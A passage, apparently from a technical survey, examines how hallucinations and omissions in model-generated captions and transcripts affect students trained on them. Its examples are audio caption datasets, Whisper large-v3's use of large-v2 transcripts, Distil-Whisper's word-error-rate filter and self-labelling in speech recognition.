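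An earlier study could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of other differences between captions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 400,000 web images with three kinds of caption. They had GPT-4o list the objects in a sample of captions and check three times whether each was in the image. They then wrote 200 prompts for each of four common types of captioning error (position, colour, quantity, and features such as open or closed eyes) and had GPT-4o judge whether the generated images followed the prompts.

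| Training captions | Objects per caption | Absent objects | Position | Colour | Quantity | Features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 2.1 | 18.8% | 27% | 43% | 19% | 57% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 6.5 | 19.7% | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% |

The original text was no more accurate per object than the model-written captions, although it was less than a tenth as long. Share-Captioner had the highest hallucination rate, yet the student model trained on its captions performed best. But with 800 prompts, differences of less than about five points could be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that hallucinations are harmless.

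Yu and colleagues also tried reducing the generator's attention to words that LLaVA could predict from the preceding text without the image. This raised the average by 1.5 points for both captioners, which is within the margin of error. With LLaVA's captions, accuracy on quantities fell from 21% to 12%.

Caption length complicates such comparisons, because generators do best with prompts like their training captions. *i1* trained generators on different mixtures of long and short captions and tested them on GenEval, whose prompts are short. Its scores run from 0 to 1:

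| Training captions | Original short prompts | Prompts expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 40% long | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A test using only the original prompts would have led the builders to reject the better generator. This mismatch may also explain why Lai and colleagues found that training on longer captions alone gave a lower GenEval score than training on web text (59.1 against 62.3). Mixing the two raised the score to 67.4.

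To isolate the effect of errors, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated videos of coloured letters moving on a black background for *Moving Alphabet*. They knew exactly what each video showed, so they could corrupt the captions by a chosen amount. They trained 35 video generators on the same 50,000 videos, varying the share of stated attributes that were correct and the share of true attributes that the captions mentioned.

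Even small error rates in the captions made the generated letters much less accurate. When the share of correct attributes fell from 99% to 95%, the match between the generated letters and the real ones dropped from 12.4 to 6.6 decibels, nearly a fourfold increase in pixel error. This is partly because each letter has seven attributes, so a 5% error rate in each leaves only about 70% of letters with a fully correct description. With half of the attributes wrong, the generator produced the right colour 21% of the time, compared with 95% for accurate captions.

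These errors were random, but an image or video generator usually samples its output, so it can reproduce them. When captions were moderately corrupted, fine-tuning on a small set of accurate captions recovered at most 55% of the lost image quality. Real captions have more context and real generators are trained on far more data, so the sharp drop at 95% may not occur in practice. The general result agrees with *CAPEval*.

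Leaving out details also reduced the match, which fell from 12.3 to 4.8 decibels when captions mentioned only 30% of the attributes, all correctly. When Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of colour, each generator produced some colours more often than others, and the random seed determined which. The same happened with size. The direction of movement remained balanced because the captions still gave the start and end positions. A builder who shortens captions to avoid errors should therefore keep the attributes that users will want to control, and check those most carefully.

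## Audio captions written from tags, video or another model's hearing

In most image captioning, at least one model in the pipeline receives the picture, but some of the largest collections of audio captions come from a language model that had only the text attached to each clip. Others rely partly on the video the sound came from. The source of the information affects whether the typical errors are missing sounds, things that are visible but not audible, or sounds that a model invented.

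### Rewriting tags and descriptions

*WavCaps* (Mei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to caption 403,050 audio clips by rewriting the text that came with them. About 262,000 clips came from Freesound, a site where people share recordings, and 108,000 from a part of AudioSet in which people had marked when each sound occurs. Most of the rest came from the BBC's archive of sound effects. One Freesound description included the place where a book fell, "the Stanford University library west stacks". ChatGPT left out the library and wrote "A book is falling down a staircase."

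Freesound descriptions are often useless, so Mei and colleagues dropped clips whose description was shared by more than five clips, usually because someone had uploaded a batch with the same text. They also dropped clips shorter than one second. These two filters removed about 265,000 clips. ChatGPT returned "Failure" for descriptions unrelated to sound, such as "After 2h and 15min. Excerpt." Another program searched the captions for names of people and places. ChatGPT rewrote the captions it flagged, and Mei and colleagues discarded any that still contained a name.

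None of these steps checks a caption against the sound. If an uploader describes footsteps and leaves out the rain, the caption will leave it out too. The rewriter is also prompted to use general terms instead of names, so a Tasmanian devil became "an animal". It can add details too. For a clip tagged with a woman's speech and then a whoosh, ChatGPT wrote "A woman is speaking while something whooshes", although the tags gave only the order of the sounds, not whether they overlapped.

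Eight people listened to 160 of the Freesound clips and gave the captions an average of 3.89 out of 5 for accuracy. When they compared these captions with the human ones in Clotho, they most often judged that ChatGPT's version covered some of the same events and omitted others. Captions that differed greatly from Clotho's still averaged 3.17. Clotho's annotators had only the audio, while an uploader often knows what made the sound, so a disagreement with a human caption is not always ChatGPT's mistake.

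The captions are useful for training despite the gaps. Mei and colleagues trained the same retrieval model on WavCaps and on LAION-Audio-630K, which has more clips but mostly unprocessed descriptions. Given a caption from AudioCaps, the model trained on WavCaps ranked the right clip first 28.6% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the one trained on LAION-Audio-630K. Some of that lead may come from the AudioSet clips in WavCaps, because AudioCaps is also drawn from AudioSet. On Clotho, whose clips come from Freesound, the lead was smaller (16.5% against 13.8%).

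### Adding what the video shows

*Auto-ACD* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides captions for 1.5 million clips from AudioSet and VGGSound, two collections of web videos. Four vision models described the middle frame of each video, including its objects and the kind of place, and two audio models supplied tags and a short caption. ChatGPT combined these outputs with the datasets' own labels into a sentence of at most 24 words. Its instructions were to infer where the sound occurred but leave out anything inaudible, such as colours. In one caption, a woman speaks softly among chirping birds, "creating a serene atmosphere in a garden". The birds and the voice are audible, but the sound alone may not be enough to tell a garden from a park.

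Sun and colleagues removed about 400,000 videos whose picture was a poor guide to the sound. They dropped AudioSet videos labelled with both speech and music, because many are explanatory videos with background music. They also ran a synchronisation model five times on each remaining AudioSet video and dropped those that failed all five times.

In a manual check of 1,000 captions, 92.4% matched the audio and 4.4% contained information that can't be heard in it. At that rate, about 66,000 captions in the full dataset would contain such information. A stricter check would probably find more, since the model was prompted to give a location in every caption and the checkers seem to have accepted plausible locations.

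Captions that mention the place can teach a student about sound, because a large hall and a small room sound different. Sun and colleagues trained a student on the VGGSound part of Auto-ACD and asked it to classify acoustic environments in AudioSet. It was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for an existing CLAP model. Adding the much larger AudioSet part of Auto-ACD raised the share of AudioCaps clips for which the student ranked a correct caption first from 50.5% to 53.7%, but lowered that share on Clotho from 24.2% to 17.7%. AudioCaps' annotators could consult the tags and the video, so visual knowledge may help a student match their captions but not Clotho's. The difference could also arise because AudioCaps and most of Auto-ACD share a source.

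*Sound-VECaps* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used more of the video. A vision-language model captioned one frame per second, an audio captioner described the sound, and a Llama model combined their text with the AudioSet labels. Captions of videos with a still image tended to describe the image and leave out the sound, so the researchers removed videos in which more than 80% of the frames were the same. This left 1.66 million clips, each with two captions. The full caption averages 40 words and includes colours, shapes and on-screen text. The shorter one averages 31 words and is supposed to include only audible content and descriptions of the surroundings.

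Some visual details survive in the audible version. Harju and Mesaros (2025), in *Sound event detection with audio-text models and heterogeneous temporal annotations*, quote a caption that begins "Music is playing while a camera captures the urban scene, with a ferris wheel" and goes on to list a boat, a hospital building and a park. They don't estimate how common such captions are. Text alone is a weak basis for removing them, because a boat mentioned in a caption may or may not be audible.

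For students that generate sound, the visual details may help. Yuan and colleagues trained the same generator on the full captions and on the audible ones, then measured how far the statistics of its output were from those of real recordings (lower is better). With AudioCaps captions as prompts, the distance was 1.49 for the full version and 1.65 for the audible one. With longer prompts written by their own pipeline and stripped of visual details, it was 0.96 and 1.64. The audible version did better with the AudioCaps prompts on a second measure, which compares the kinds of sound in the generated and real clips. Yuan and colleagues also say that the visual content made students do poorly at tasks that depend on sound alone, such as audio captioning, but they give no scores for these tasks.

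Harju and Mesaros trained a different kind of student, a detector that marks when each of 50 kinds of sound occurs. It received the audio and, half of the time, the supposedly audible caption from Sound-VECaps. They tested it with several kinds of text:

| Text in training | Text at test time | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.223 |
| Sound-VECaps | None | 0.180 |
| Sound-VECaps | Human captions | 0.246 |
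| Sound-VECaps | Correct tags | 0.252 |
| Sound-VECaps | Correct tags and five wrong ones | 0.214 |
| Sound-VECaps | Sound-VECaps | 0.277 |

The detector had come to depend on the text. Without it, the detector scored lower than one trained on audio alone, and five wrong tags cancelled the benefit of the correct ones. The score of 0.277 also overstates how useful the captions are, because the Llama model that wrote them had the clips' AudioSet labels, which partly reveal the answers.

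This experiment shows that a student model that receives captions as input can be misled by errors in them. It doesn't isolate the harm from visual details left in the captions, because Harju and Mesaros added wrong tags only at test time and did not train a second detector on captions cleaned of those details.

Visual detail in an audio caption is sometimes intended. *Learning to See through Sound* (2025) trains a captioner on sound and video together so that it can reconstruct visual content from sound alone. That may suit someone searching a video archive, but it is hallucination in a system that must report only what a microphone picked up.

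### Captions from a model that listens

In *AudioSetCaps* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the audio-language model Qwen-Audio-Chat first described each clip as a whole from its audio, then answered questions about any speech (the speaker's emotion, gender and language) and any music (genre and instruments). Mistral 7B, a small language model, merged the answers with AudioSet's human-checked labels into a caption of up to 50 words. The main dataset has 1.9 million captions, and Bai and colleagues later used the same method on another 4.2 million clips. Because Mistral's prompt included the labels, even these captions come only partly from the audio.

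A CLAP model then scored how well the caption and the plain labels each matched the audio. If the caption scored lower, Mistral wrote another. In one case, the rejected caption ended by noting the absence of speech and music, and its replacement was about rushing water. But the test only compares the caption with the labels, so if the only label is "music", a caption that correctly describes a piano but adds an invented guitar may still score higher.

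Listening models typically err by inventing sounds. Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) used these captions in *Omni-R1* and noticed hallucinations, "especially about music not present in the audio". An example they included in a prompt suggests one way such errors arise. The audio model had described a clip with the sentence "A plane engine roars as it taxis and takes off." When next asked about speech, it reported a male voice, "possibly English", speaking that sentence. It had almost certainly mistaken its own earlier answer for words in the recording. Asking questions in sequence gives the model more chances to supply detail, but each answer becomes part of the next prompt.

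Bai and colleagues counted mentions of ten music genres in each dataset and had at least five people rate each text for 79 clips on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Text | Number of captions | Average words | Genre mentions per 100 captions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavCaps | 403,050 | 8 | 1 | 3.70 |
| Auto-ACD | 1.5 million | 18 | 14 | 3.60 |
| Sound-VECaps | 1.66 million | 31 or 40 | 8 | – |
| AudioSetCaps | 1.9 million | 28 | 36 | 3.70 |
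| AudioCaps (human) | about 50,000 | 9 | – | 3.79 |
| AudioSet labels | – | – | – | 3.81 |

AudioSetCaps mentions genres more than four times as often as Sound-VECaps, although both describe AudioSet clips. Bai and colleagues present this as richer coverage. Some of it must be, since their pipeline includes direct questions about genre, but given what Rouditchenko and colleagues noticed, some is probably invented. The ratings can't distinguish real detail from invented detail, because raters gave a single score for accuracy, completeness and false information together. Plain labels, which contain hardly any detail, scored highest.

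AudioSetCaps captions work best for training when combined with some human-written captions. A retrieval student trained on AudioSetCaps alone ranked the right AudioCaps clip first in 30.8% of searches, and adding the human captions of AudioCaps and Clotho raised this to 40.3%. After further training on AudioCaps, however, the student that started with AudioSetCaps alone was slightly ahead, at 44.4% against 42.9%. A builder who plans to fine-tune on human captions anyway may not need them in the first stage.

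### Counting invented sounds

Counting invented sounds requires a list of what is in each clip. ECHO applies the idea behind CHAIR, the measure of absent objects in image captions, to sound, and coverage shows how much the caption leaves out:

ECHO = sounds mentioned that are not in the clip ÷ all sounds mentioned

coverage = sounds in the clip that the caption mentions ÷ all sounds in the clip

Suppose a clip contains an engine and wind, and the caption mentions an engine and a man speaking. One of the two sounds mentioned is invented, so ECHO is 50%. The caption mentions one of the two real sounds, so coverage is also 50%. A builder needs both figures, because a captioner can keep ECHO low by writing very little. Yuan and colleagues report that about 2,500 clips in WavCaps have the caption "Music is playing", which may well be accurate for all of them but gives little detail.

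Both measures are only as accurate as the list. Mei and colleagues point out that most AudioSet clips have a single label. If a clip's only label is "Speech" and the caption correctly mentions a barking dog, ECHO counts the dog as invented. A list made by people who have listened to the whole clip avoids this, but takes about as much work as the manual audit of LAION-BVD's audio captions.

Neither measure deals well with visual details left in a caption. A program that extracts only sounds from a caption will ignore a mention of a Ferris wheel in the background. A builder using captions based on video should count inaudible details separately, as Sun and colleagues did.

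### Collected captions or a single captioner

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, compared two sets of captions using four audio encoders. They connected each encoder to the same Qwen language model and trained only the connector between them. The language model first wrote a response to each caption. The connector then learned to convert the captioned sound into vectors that make the model write the same response.

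One set of captions came from CaptionStew, a compilation of open datasets, and the other from Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, a recent audio captioning model. Zhou and colleagues call the first set "ground truth", but it includes WavCaps and AudioSetCaps, so language models wrote many of its captions too. The comparison is therefore between captions from many sources and captions from one model, not between human and model captions.

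The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from switching to the single captioner. MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro cover sound, music and speech, while MMSU covers only speech.

| Encoder | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipformer, trained to classify sounds | −2.2 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
| Whisper, trained to transcribe speech | −3.9 | −7.9 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −12.6 | −11.8 | +3.2 | −6.4 |
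| Qwen3-Omni | −1.0 | +1.4 | +4.6 | −2.2 |

The collected captions were clearly better on MMAU and MMAR for three of the encoders. The gap was almost zero for the encoder from Qwen3-Omni, which belongs to the same model family as the captioner, possibly because a captioner describes what its own encoder picks up. A student with a similar encoder can find those details in its input, but for other students they are closer to noise. However, the encoder from the previous Qwen generation had the largest gap, so coming from the same company as the captioner is not enough.

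Even with the Qwen3-Omni encoder, the two sets of captions produce models with different strengths. On MMAU, switching from the collected captions to the single captioner's lowered accuracy on sounds from 67.9% to 61.0% and raised it on speech from 55.0% to 61.0%. These changes nearly cancel in the average. Each part has only 333 questions, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain, but the gain on speech fits the results on MMSU. The captioner's long descriptions probably contain more about voices than the collected captions do.

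The training set-up can matter as much as the captions. With the collected captions, doubling the number of audio vectors the language model received per second raised the Whisper student's MMAU score from 61.0% to 66.3%. This 5.3-point gain is larger than the 3.9 points the student lost by switching captions.

### Omni-R1

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko and colleagues trained on questions that came from AudioSetCaps, after noticing the invented music, and the student's scores still rose. The chain had three steps:

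1. A Qwen audio model wrote several descriptions of each clip. Rouditchenko and colleagues name it as Qwen2-Audio, although Bai and colleagues report using its predecessor, Qwen-Audio-Chat.
2. ChatGPT, which did not receive the sound, turned the descriptions into a multiple-choice question with one correct answer and three wrong ones.
3. Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the same family as the labeller, trained on the sound and the questions.

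A guitar invented in step 1 could lead to a question in step 2 about which instrument is playing. Rouditchenko and colleagues reviewed the questions and found their quality reasonable, but acknowledge that some could ask about sounds that aren't in the audio. They don't report how many.

The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The student answered each question four times, and an answer earned a reward r of 1 if it matched ChatGPT's answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely:

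advantage = (r − average r of the four answers) ÷ standard deviation of the four

If all four answers match the label, or none do, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question. A false label therefore has an effect only if the student already gives that answer some of the time. A student from the same model family as the labeller may be more likely to give it.

Rouditchenko and colleagues also trained a student on AVQA, a set of questions written by people, and had ChatGPT write new questions for the same 40,000 clips. They then extended the method to VGGSound, using 54,000 of the resulting questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

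| Training questions | MMAU, 1,000 questions | MMAU, 9,000 questions | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 68.4 | 58.0 |
| Written by people | 68.6 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Written by ChatGPT, same clips | 69.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Written by ChatGPT, VGGSound | 71.3 | 71.2 | 63.4 |

The 2.8-point gain on the larger MMAU test is too big to be explained by which questions the test happens to contain. The 0.4-point advantage over human questions could easily be chance. We can fairly conclude that ChatGPT's questions worked about as well as the human ones for this student and these tests.

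On the larger test, the student trained on VGGSound questions improved most at music, the area where the captions contained invented details. It gained 3.7 points there, compared with 2.5 for other sounds and 2.2 for speech. The correct questions about music may have outweighed the false ones. But the music questions in MMAU are about clips of music, so a student that had also learned to report music in a recording of traffic would lose few points.

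The experiment with text alone gives another reason for caution. Rouditchenko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on AVQA's questions without the sound, and on ARC-Easy, a set of written science questions. They then tested it on the smaller MMAU test with and without sound:

| Training | Tested with sound | Tested without sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| AVQA with sound | 68.6 | 51.7 |
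| AVQA, text only | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Science questions, text only | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training on the science questions raised the score by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.7 points from human questions with sound. Qwen2-Audio improved similarly, from 52.7% to 60.2% after the science questions and to 63.2% after AVQA with sound. A model can improve on an audio test without learning anything new about sound, partly because it can answer many of the questions from their text. Higher scores in *Omni-R1* are therefore weak evidence that the captions were accurate.

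Each figure in the text-only result comes from one training run and 1,000 questions, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. Rouditchenko and colleagues didn't repeat the text-only test with ChatGPT's questions, so they can't say how much of the further rise from 68.6% to 71.3% came from better reasoning about text, more varied clips, or accurate information in the captions.

None of these experiments measured whether the student reports more invented music than before. That would require clips that people have confirmed contain no music, and a question that allows the answer "none". No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train audio students on captions with known errors and then measure which errors they repeat. The closest tests are by Hirota and colleagues for image captions and in *Moving Alphabet* for video captions. An audio version would be feasible, since all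 four caption datasets include clips from AudioSet. Researchers could train the same captioner separately on each dataset's text for a shared set of clips, then compare each trained captioner's ECHO score with that of its training captions.

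## Speech recognisers trained on machine transcripts

Researchers can measure what a student model inherits from its labeller more directly in speech recognition than in audio captioning, because many speech recordings already have transcripts.

### Two decisions about Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the first versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They tried to remove transcripts produced by other recognisers, because earlier research had found that mixing human and machine text could significantly harm translation systems, and they didn't want Whisper to learn "transcript-ese", the style of machine transcripts. Many recognisers left out normal capitalisation, question marks or paragraph breaks, so the filters looked for signs such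 as text entirely in capitals or without commas.

After training an initial model, Radford and colleagues ranked the data sources by size and by the model's error rate on them. They inspected the worst ones by hand and found machine-written captions that the filters had missed.

According to the *whisper-large-v3* model card, OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that large-v2, the previous version, had transcribed. Large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages.

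The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2022 filters were meant to remove transcripts from unknown recognisers with poor formatting. Large-v2 writes punctuation and capitals, and OpenAI could test it beforehand. The new risk is that four fifths of the data shares the tendencies of one labeller. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the machine transcripts themselves. Large-v3 had about seven times as much audio as the original models and a more detailed audio input, and the model card includes no results for a model trained on the 1 million hours alone.

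### Invented text in large-v2 and large-v3

Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. If training on large-v2's transcripts had amplified this, large-v3 should do it more often than large-v2. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested both models on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The table gives the share of clips for which each model wrote words. Turbo is a faster version of large-v3. OpenAI made it by cutting the decoder, the part that writes the text, from 32 layers to 4 and then fine-tuning the model.

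| Clips | Number | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet background noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Large-v3 invented words somewhat less often than its labeller. The difference is clearest for other sounds, since there were only 42 quiet clips. All three models wrote something for every clip if a stray full stop counts as output.

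Other reports claim that large-v3 is worse. Deepgram, which sells a competing recogniser, reports that large-v3 makes four times as many mistakes as large-v2. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) also mentions that large-v3 tends to hallucinate more, but calls the evidence anecdotal. These reports appear to concern ordinary recordings of speech, so they don't directly contradict Zolkepli's figures.

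At least one error lasted through several versions of Whisper. In GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models*, both large-v1 and large-v3 end the transcript of a recording with thanks for watching and a request to subscribe, although the recording contains neither. Large-v1 came before large-v2, so large-v2's transcripts can't have started this error, but training large-v3 on them didn't remove it either.

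Rates of invented text from different studies are hard to compare. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 99.97% of a set of urban sounds, and for 55.2% of them the text was "so". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier rate of 40.3% for the same model on other recordings. The choice of clips, the decoding settings and the definition of invented text all affect the rate, so two versions of a model should be compared within a single study.

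The design of the recogniser also affects how often it invents text. *Calm-Whisper* also tested a model based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which labels each short slice of audio without using the words it has already written. This model invented text for 13.52% of the urban sounds. Whisper's decoder predicts each word partly from the previous ones, so it can continue a plausible sentence with little support from the audio.

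### How Distil-Whisper filters its transcripts

Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, trained a smaller, faster student on large-v2's transcripts of about 21,000 hours of English speech. The audio came from nine public datasets that already had transcripts, which they used as a filter:

1. Large-v2 transcribes every clip.
2. A program standardises both transcripts so that differences in capitals, punctuation and similar details don't count.
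3. The program computes the word error rate of large-v2's transcript, with the existing transcript as the reference.
4. If the rate is above 10%, the program drops the clip.
5. The student trains on large-v2's transcripts of the remaining clips.

The existing transcript only decides whether a clip stays. Training on large-v2's text instead gave the student consistent formatting across all nine datasets.

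Suppose the existing transcript is "The nurse said the second dose was due at nine on Friday", which has 12 words. If large-v2 writes "five" instead of "nine", the word error rate is 1/12, or 8.3%, so the clip stays and the student trains on the wrong time. If large-v2 gets every word right but adds "thank you" at the end, the rate is 2/12, or 16.7%, and the program drops the clip.

The same filter is stricter for short clips than for long ones. One error puts a clip of nine words or fewer over 10%, while a clip of 80 words, about half a minute of speech, can pass with up to eight errors. An invented "thanks for watching" would add 3.75 percentage points to the 80-word clip's error rate.

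A builder could catch more of these by also counting consecutive errors. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* defines a fabrication rate as the number of times per hour that at least N words in a row are inserted or substituted. With N set to three, an inserted "thanks for watching" would count regardless of the clip's length.

Gandhi and colleagues trained students with different thresholds and measured their word error rates on validation data. Some of this data came from the training datasets and some from other sources:

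| Threshold | Data dropped | Error rate, same datasets | Error rate, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

On test data from sources not used in training, nearly all of the gain came from dropping the worst 6.2% of the training data. Lowering the filter's threshold from 80% to 10% discarded another 39% of the data and improved the score on those sources by only 0.1 points. The lower threshold helped more on validation data from the training datasets, but some of that gain may come from style, because the filter keeps transcripts that agree with how a dataset's own transcribers write, and the validation data uses the same conventions. These were also short training runs, and Gandhi and colleagues note that longer training might favour keeping more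 data.

### Comparing the student with its labeller

The student has about half as many parameters as large-v2 and is 5.8 times faster. On short clips from other sources, its average word error rate was 10.1%, compared with 9.1% for large-v2. On long recordings the two were almost equal, but they made different kinds of error:

| Long recordings | Large-v2 | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated five-word sequences | 23,792 | 18,503 |
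| Inserted words | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Substituted words | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Omitted words | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Word error rate | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The student inserted about a third fewer words than its labeller and repeated itself less, but it substituted more words, which nearly cancelled the benefit. Gandhi and colleagues found the same pattern in a second student, trained from a medium-sized Whisper model.

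The near tie on long recordings depends on how large-v2 processes them. For the results in the table, both models transcribed overlapping chunks separately, and a program joined the transcripts. Large-v2 was more accurate with Whisper's original method, which works through a recording in order. Its word error rate was then 10.4%, lower than the student's.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction in insertions came from the filter. The student's decoder has only 2 layers instead of 32, which could make it less likely to continue a sentence on its own. But a smaller decoder doesn't always help. Zolkepli tested models on 1,440 clips in which a sound or word repeats a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, turbo, which has a smaller decoder than large-v3, produced at least 18.3 times as many repeats as the recording contained, while the figure for large-v3 was 1.00. Researchers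 could separate the two causes by counting insertions by students trained with and without the filter.

The student could also inherit errors without training on a single wrong transcript. It started with an exact copy of large-v2's encoder, which stayed frozen, and with two of its decoder layers. Its training loss also had two parts:

loss = next-word loss on large-v2's transcript + 0.8 × divergence

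The divergence is smallest when the student's probability for every possible next token matches large-v2's. If large-v2 writes the correct word but gives a wrong one a probability of 40%, the clip passes the filter and the student still learns to give the wrong word that probability.

### Errors that both transcripts share

The filter detects disagreement, so it can't find a mistake that appears in both transcripts. Suppose a speaker says "he been working" and both transcripts have "he has been working". The word error rate between them is zero, and the student learns to replace the speaker's dialect with standard English.

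The two transcripts are more likely to share mistakes when they have a common origin. Large-v2 was trained on transcripts from the web, and some of the nine datasets also come from the web, so its training data may have included the same text that was later used to check its output. Radford and colleagues removed duplicates of only one dataset, the TED-LIUM collection of talks, because they were mainly concerned about overlap with their test data. An older recogniser could also have influenced both large-v2 and the existing transcript through machine-written captions.

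In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) conclude that recognisers with low word error rates can still hallucinate dangerously. They used GPT-4o mini to compare the output of 20 recognisers with reference transcripts and mark hallucinations. But people checked its decisions only on transcripts with word error rates above 60%, so the check shows little about how well GPT-4o mini finds hallucinations in transcripts that a 10% filter would keep.

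### Accents and dialects

The filter also removes clips because the labeller is bad at them, which affects some speakers more than others. Suppose every clip has 20 words, so a clip stays if it has at most two errors. If each word has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of keeping a clip is

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ + 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

After filtering, 92% of clips remain for speakers with an error rate of 5%, and 56% for speakers with an error rate of 12%. If the second group recorded 10% of the original clips, it would have only 6.3% of those that remain. These would also be its easiest clips, so the student would train on few examples of the pronunciations that its labeller tends to get wrong.

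Measurements suggest that such differences are real. OpenAI's model card reports uneven accuracy across accents and dialects, and possibly higher error rates for speakers of some genders, races and ages. Atwany and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between how much recognisers hallucinated and how far the speech differed from a standard collection of audiobook recordings.

Zolkepli summarises an earlier study of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. A word error rate filter would catch many of these errors, but it would also remove the speakers' clips from the training data.

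None of these studies measured how many clips a filter removed from each group. Gandhi and colleagues' threshold experiments give only the overall share removed. A builder who knows the speakers' accents can calculate the share for each accent before training. If one group loses far more clips than the others, people could transcribe some of its dropped clips instead of leaving them out.

A student can still do better than its labeller on dialects. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024), which develops filters for audio without existing transcripts, cites a study in which a student outperformed its Whisper labeller on average across several Arabic dialects. A student with a better average can do worse on one dialect, so builders should check each dialect separately.

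### Recent corpora and the missing examples of silence

Labelling with Whisper has grown since 2023. Zolkepli gives Granary, a 2025 NVIDIA corpus covering 25 languages, as a prominent example. Its pipeline cuts recordings into segments, transcribes them in two passes, filters out hallucinations and restores punctuation. NVIDIA then trained two recognisers on Granary, Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3. Zolkepli cites NVIDIA's figures for average word error rate across the 25 languages, which are 8.1% for Canary and 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. The practice can therefore produce a recogniser more accurate than Whisper, though Zolkepli gives no error rate for the filtered transcripts.

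Zolkepli argues that such filters remove the evidence of hallucination but don't stop the student from hallucinating. When a program drops every clip for which Whisper invented a sentence over music, the student never learns to output nothing for those clips. Cutting recordings to the parts with speech has a similar effect. Zolkepli searched several collections for long runs of repeated tokens and for words transcribed where a speech detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet but only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech. Both include audio from YouTube, but GigaSpeech's clips contain only segments with speech.

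The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test it by comparing a filtered student such as Distil-Whisper with its labeller. The student's lower insertion rate suggests that filtering can reduce invented text in long recordings of speech, but we can't infer from it what the student does with a clip that has no speech.

Adding clips without speech to the training data is a common remedy, and NVIDIA did so for Canary. It isn't always enough, since the original Whisper models also trained on some silent segments, with a special marker as the correct output. It can also make a model miss real speech. One version of Whisper that a Malaysian group fine-tuned with such clips wrote words for only 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, while the OpenAI model that Zolkepli compared it with recovered 69.8%. Zolkepli blames the silent clips, but the group had also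 specialised the model in Malay, which could explain part of the loss.

Zolkepli's own remedy was to add synthesised speech recordings of the commonly invented phrases, so that the model trained on "thank you for watching" both as a hallucination and as real speech. In 32 of 33 pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in whether they trained on these recordings, the model that did recovered more spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, it also wrote words for fewer real clips that contained no voice.

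### Omissions in a model that labels its own data

The machine transcripts used to train Distil-Whisper could be checked against existing transcripts. This check isn't possible when a model labels untranscribed recordings for its own training, so its errors can feed back into that training.

Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026), in *Pay Attention to CTC*, studied this in Unified Speech Recognition (USR), a model that recognises speech from sound, lip movements or both. USR's labeller is a running average of the student's weights. After each training step,

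labeller's weights = τ × old labeller's weights + (1 − τ) × student's weights

where τ starts at 0.998 and rises to 1. If the student learns a bad habit, the labeller gradually picks it up and writes it into later labels.

USR has a CTC output, which follows the recording in order, and a decoder, which, like Whisper's, predicts each token using the ones before it. Each output learned from the labeller's matching output, so nothing corrected the decoder when it lost alignment with the recording.

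In the main experiments, people had transcribed only 30 hours of the training data, and no transcribed clip lasted longer than about six seconds. On longer clips the decoder often skipped or repeated text. In one example it skipped the 20 words between "break this cycle of" and "every yoga class". In another it wrote "Sharry says" dozens of times.

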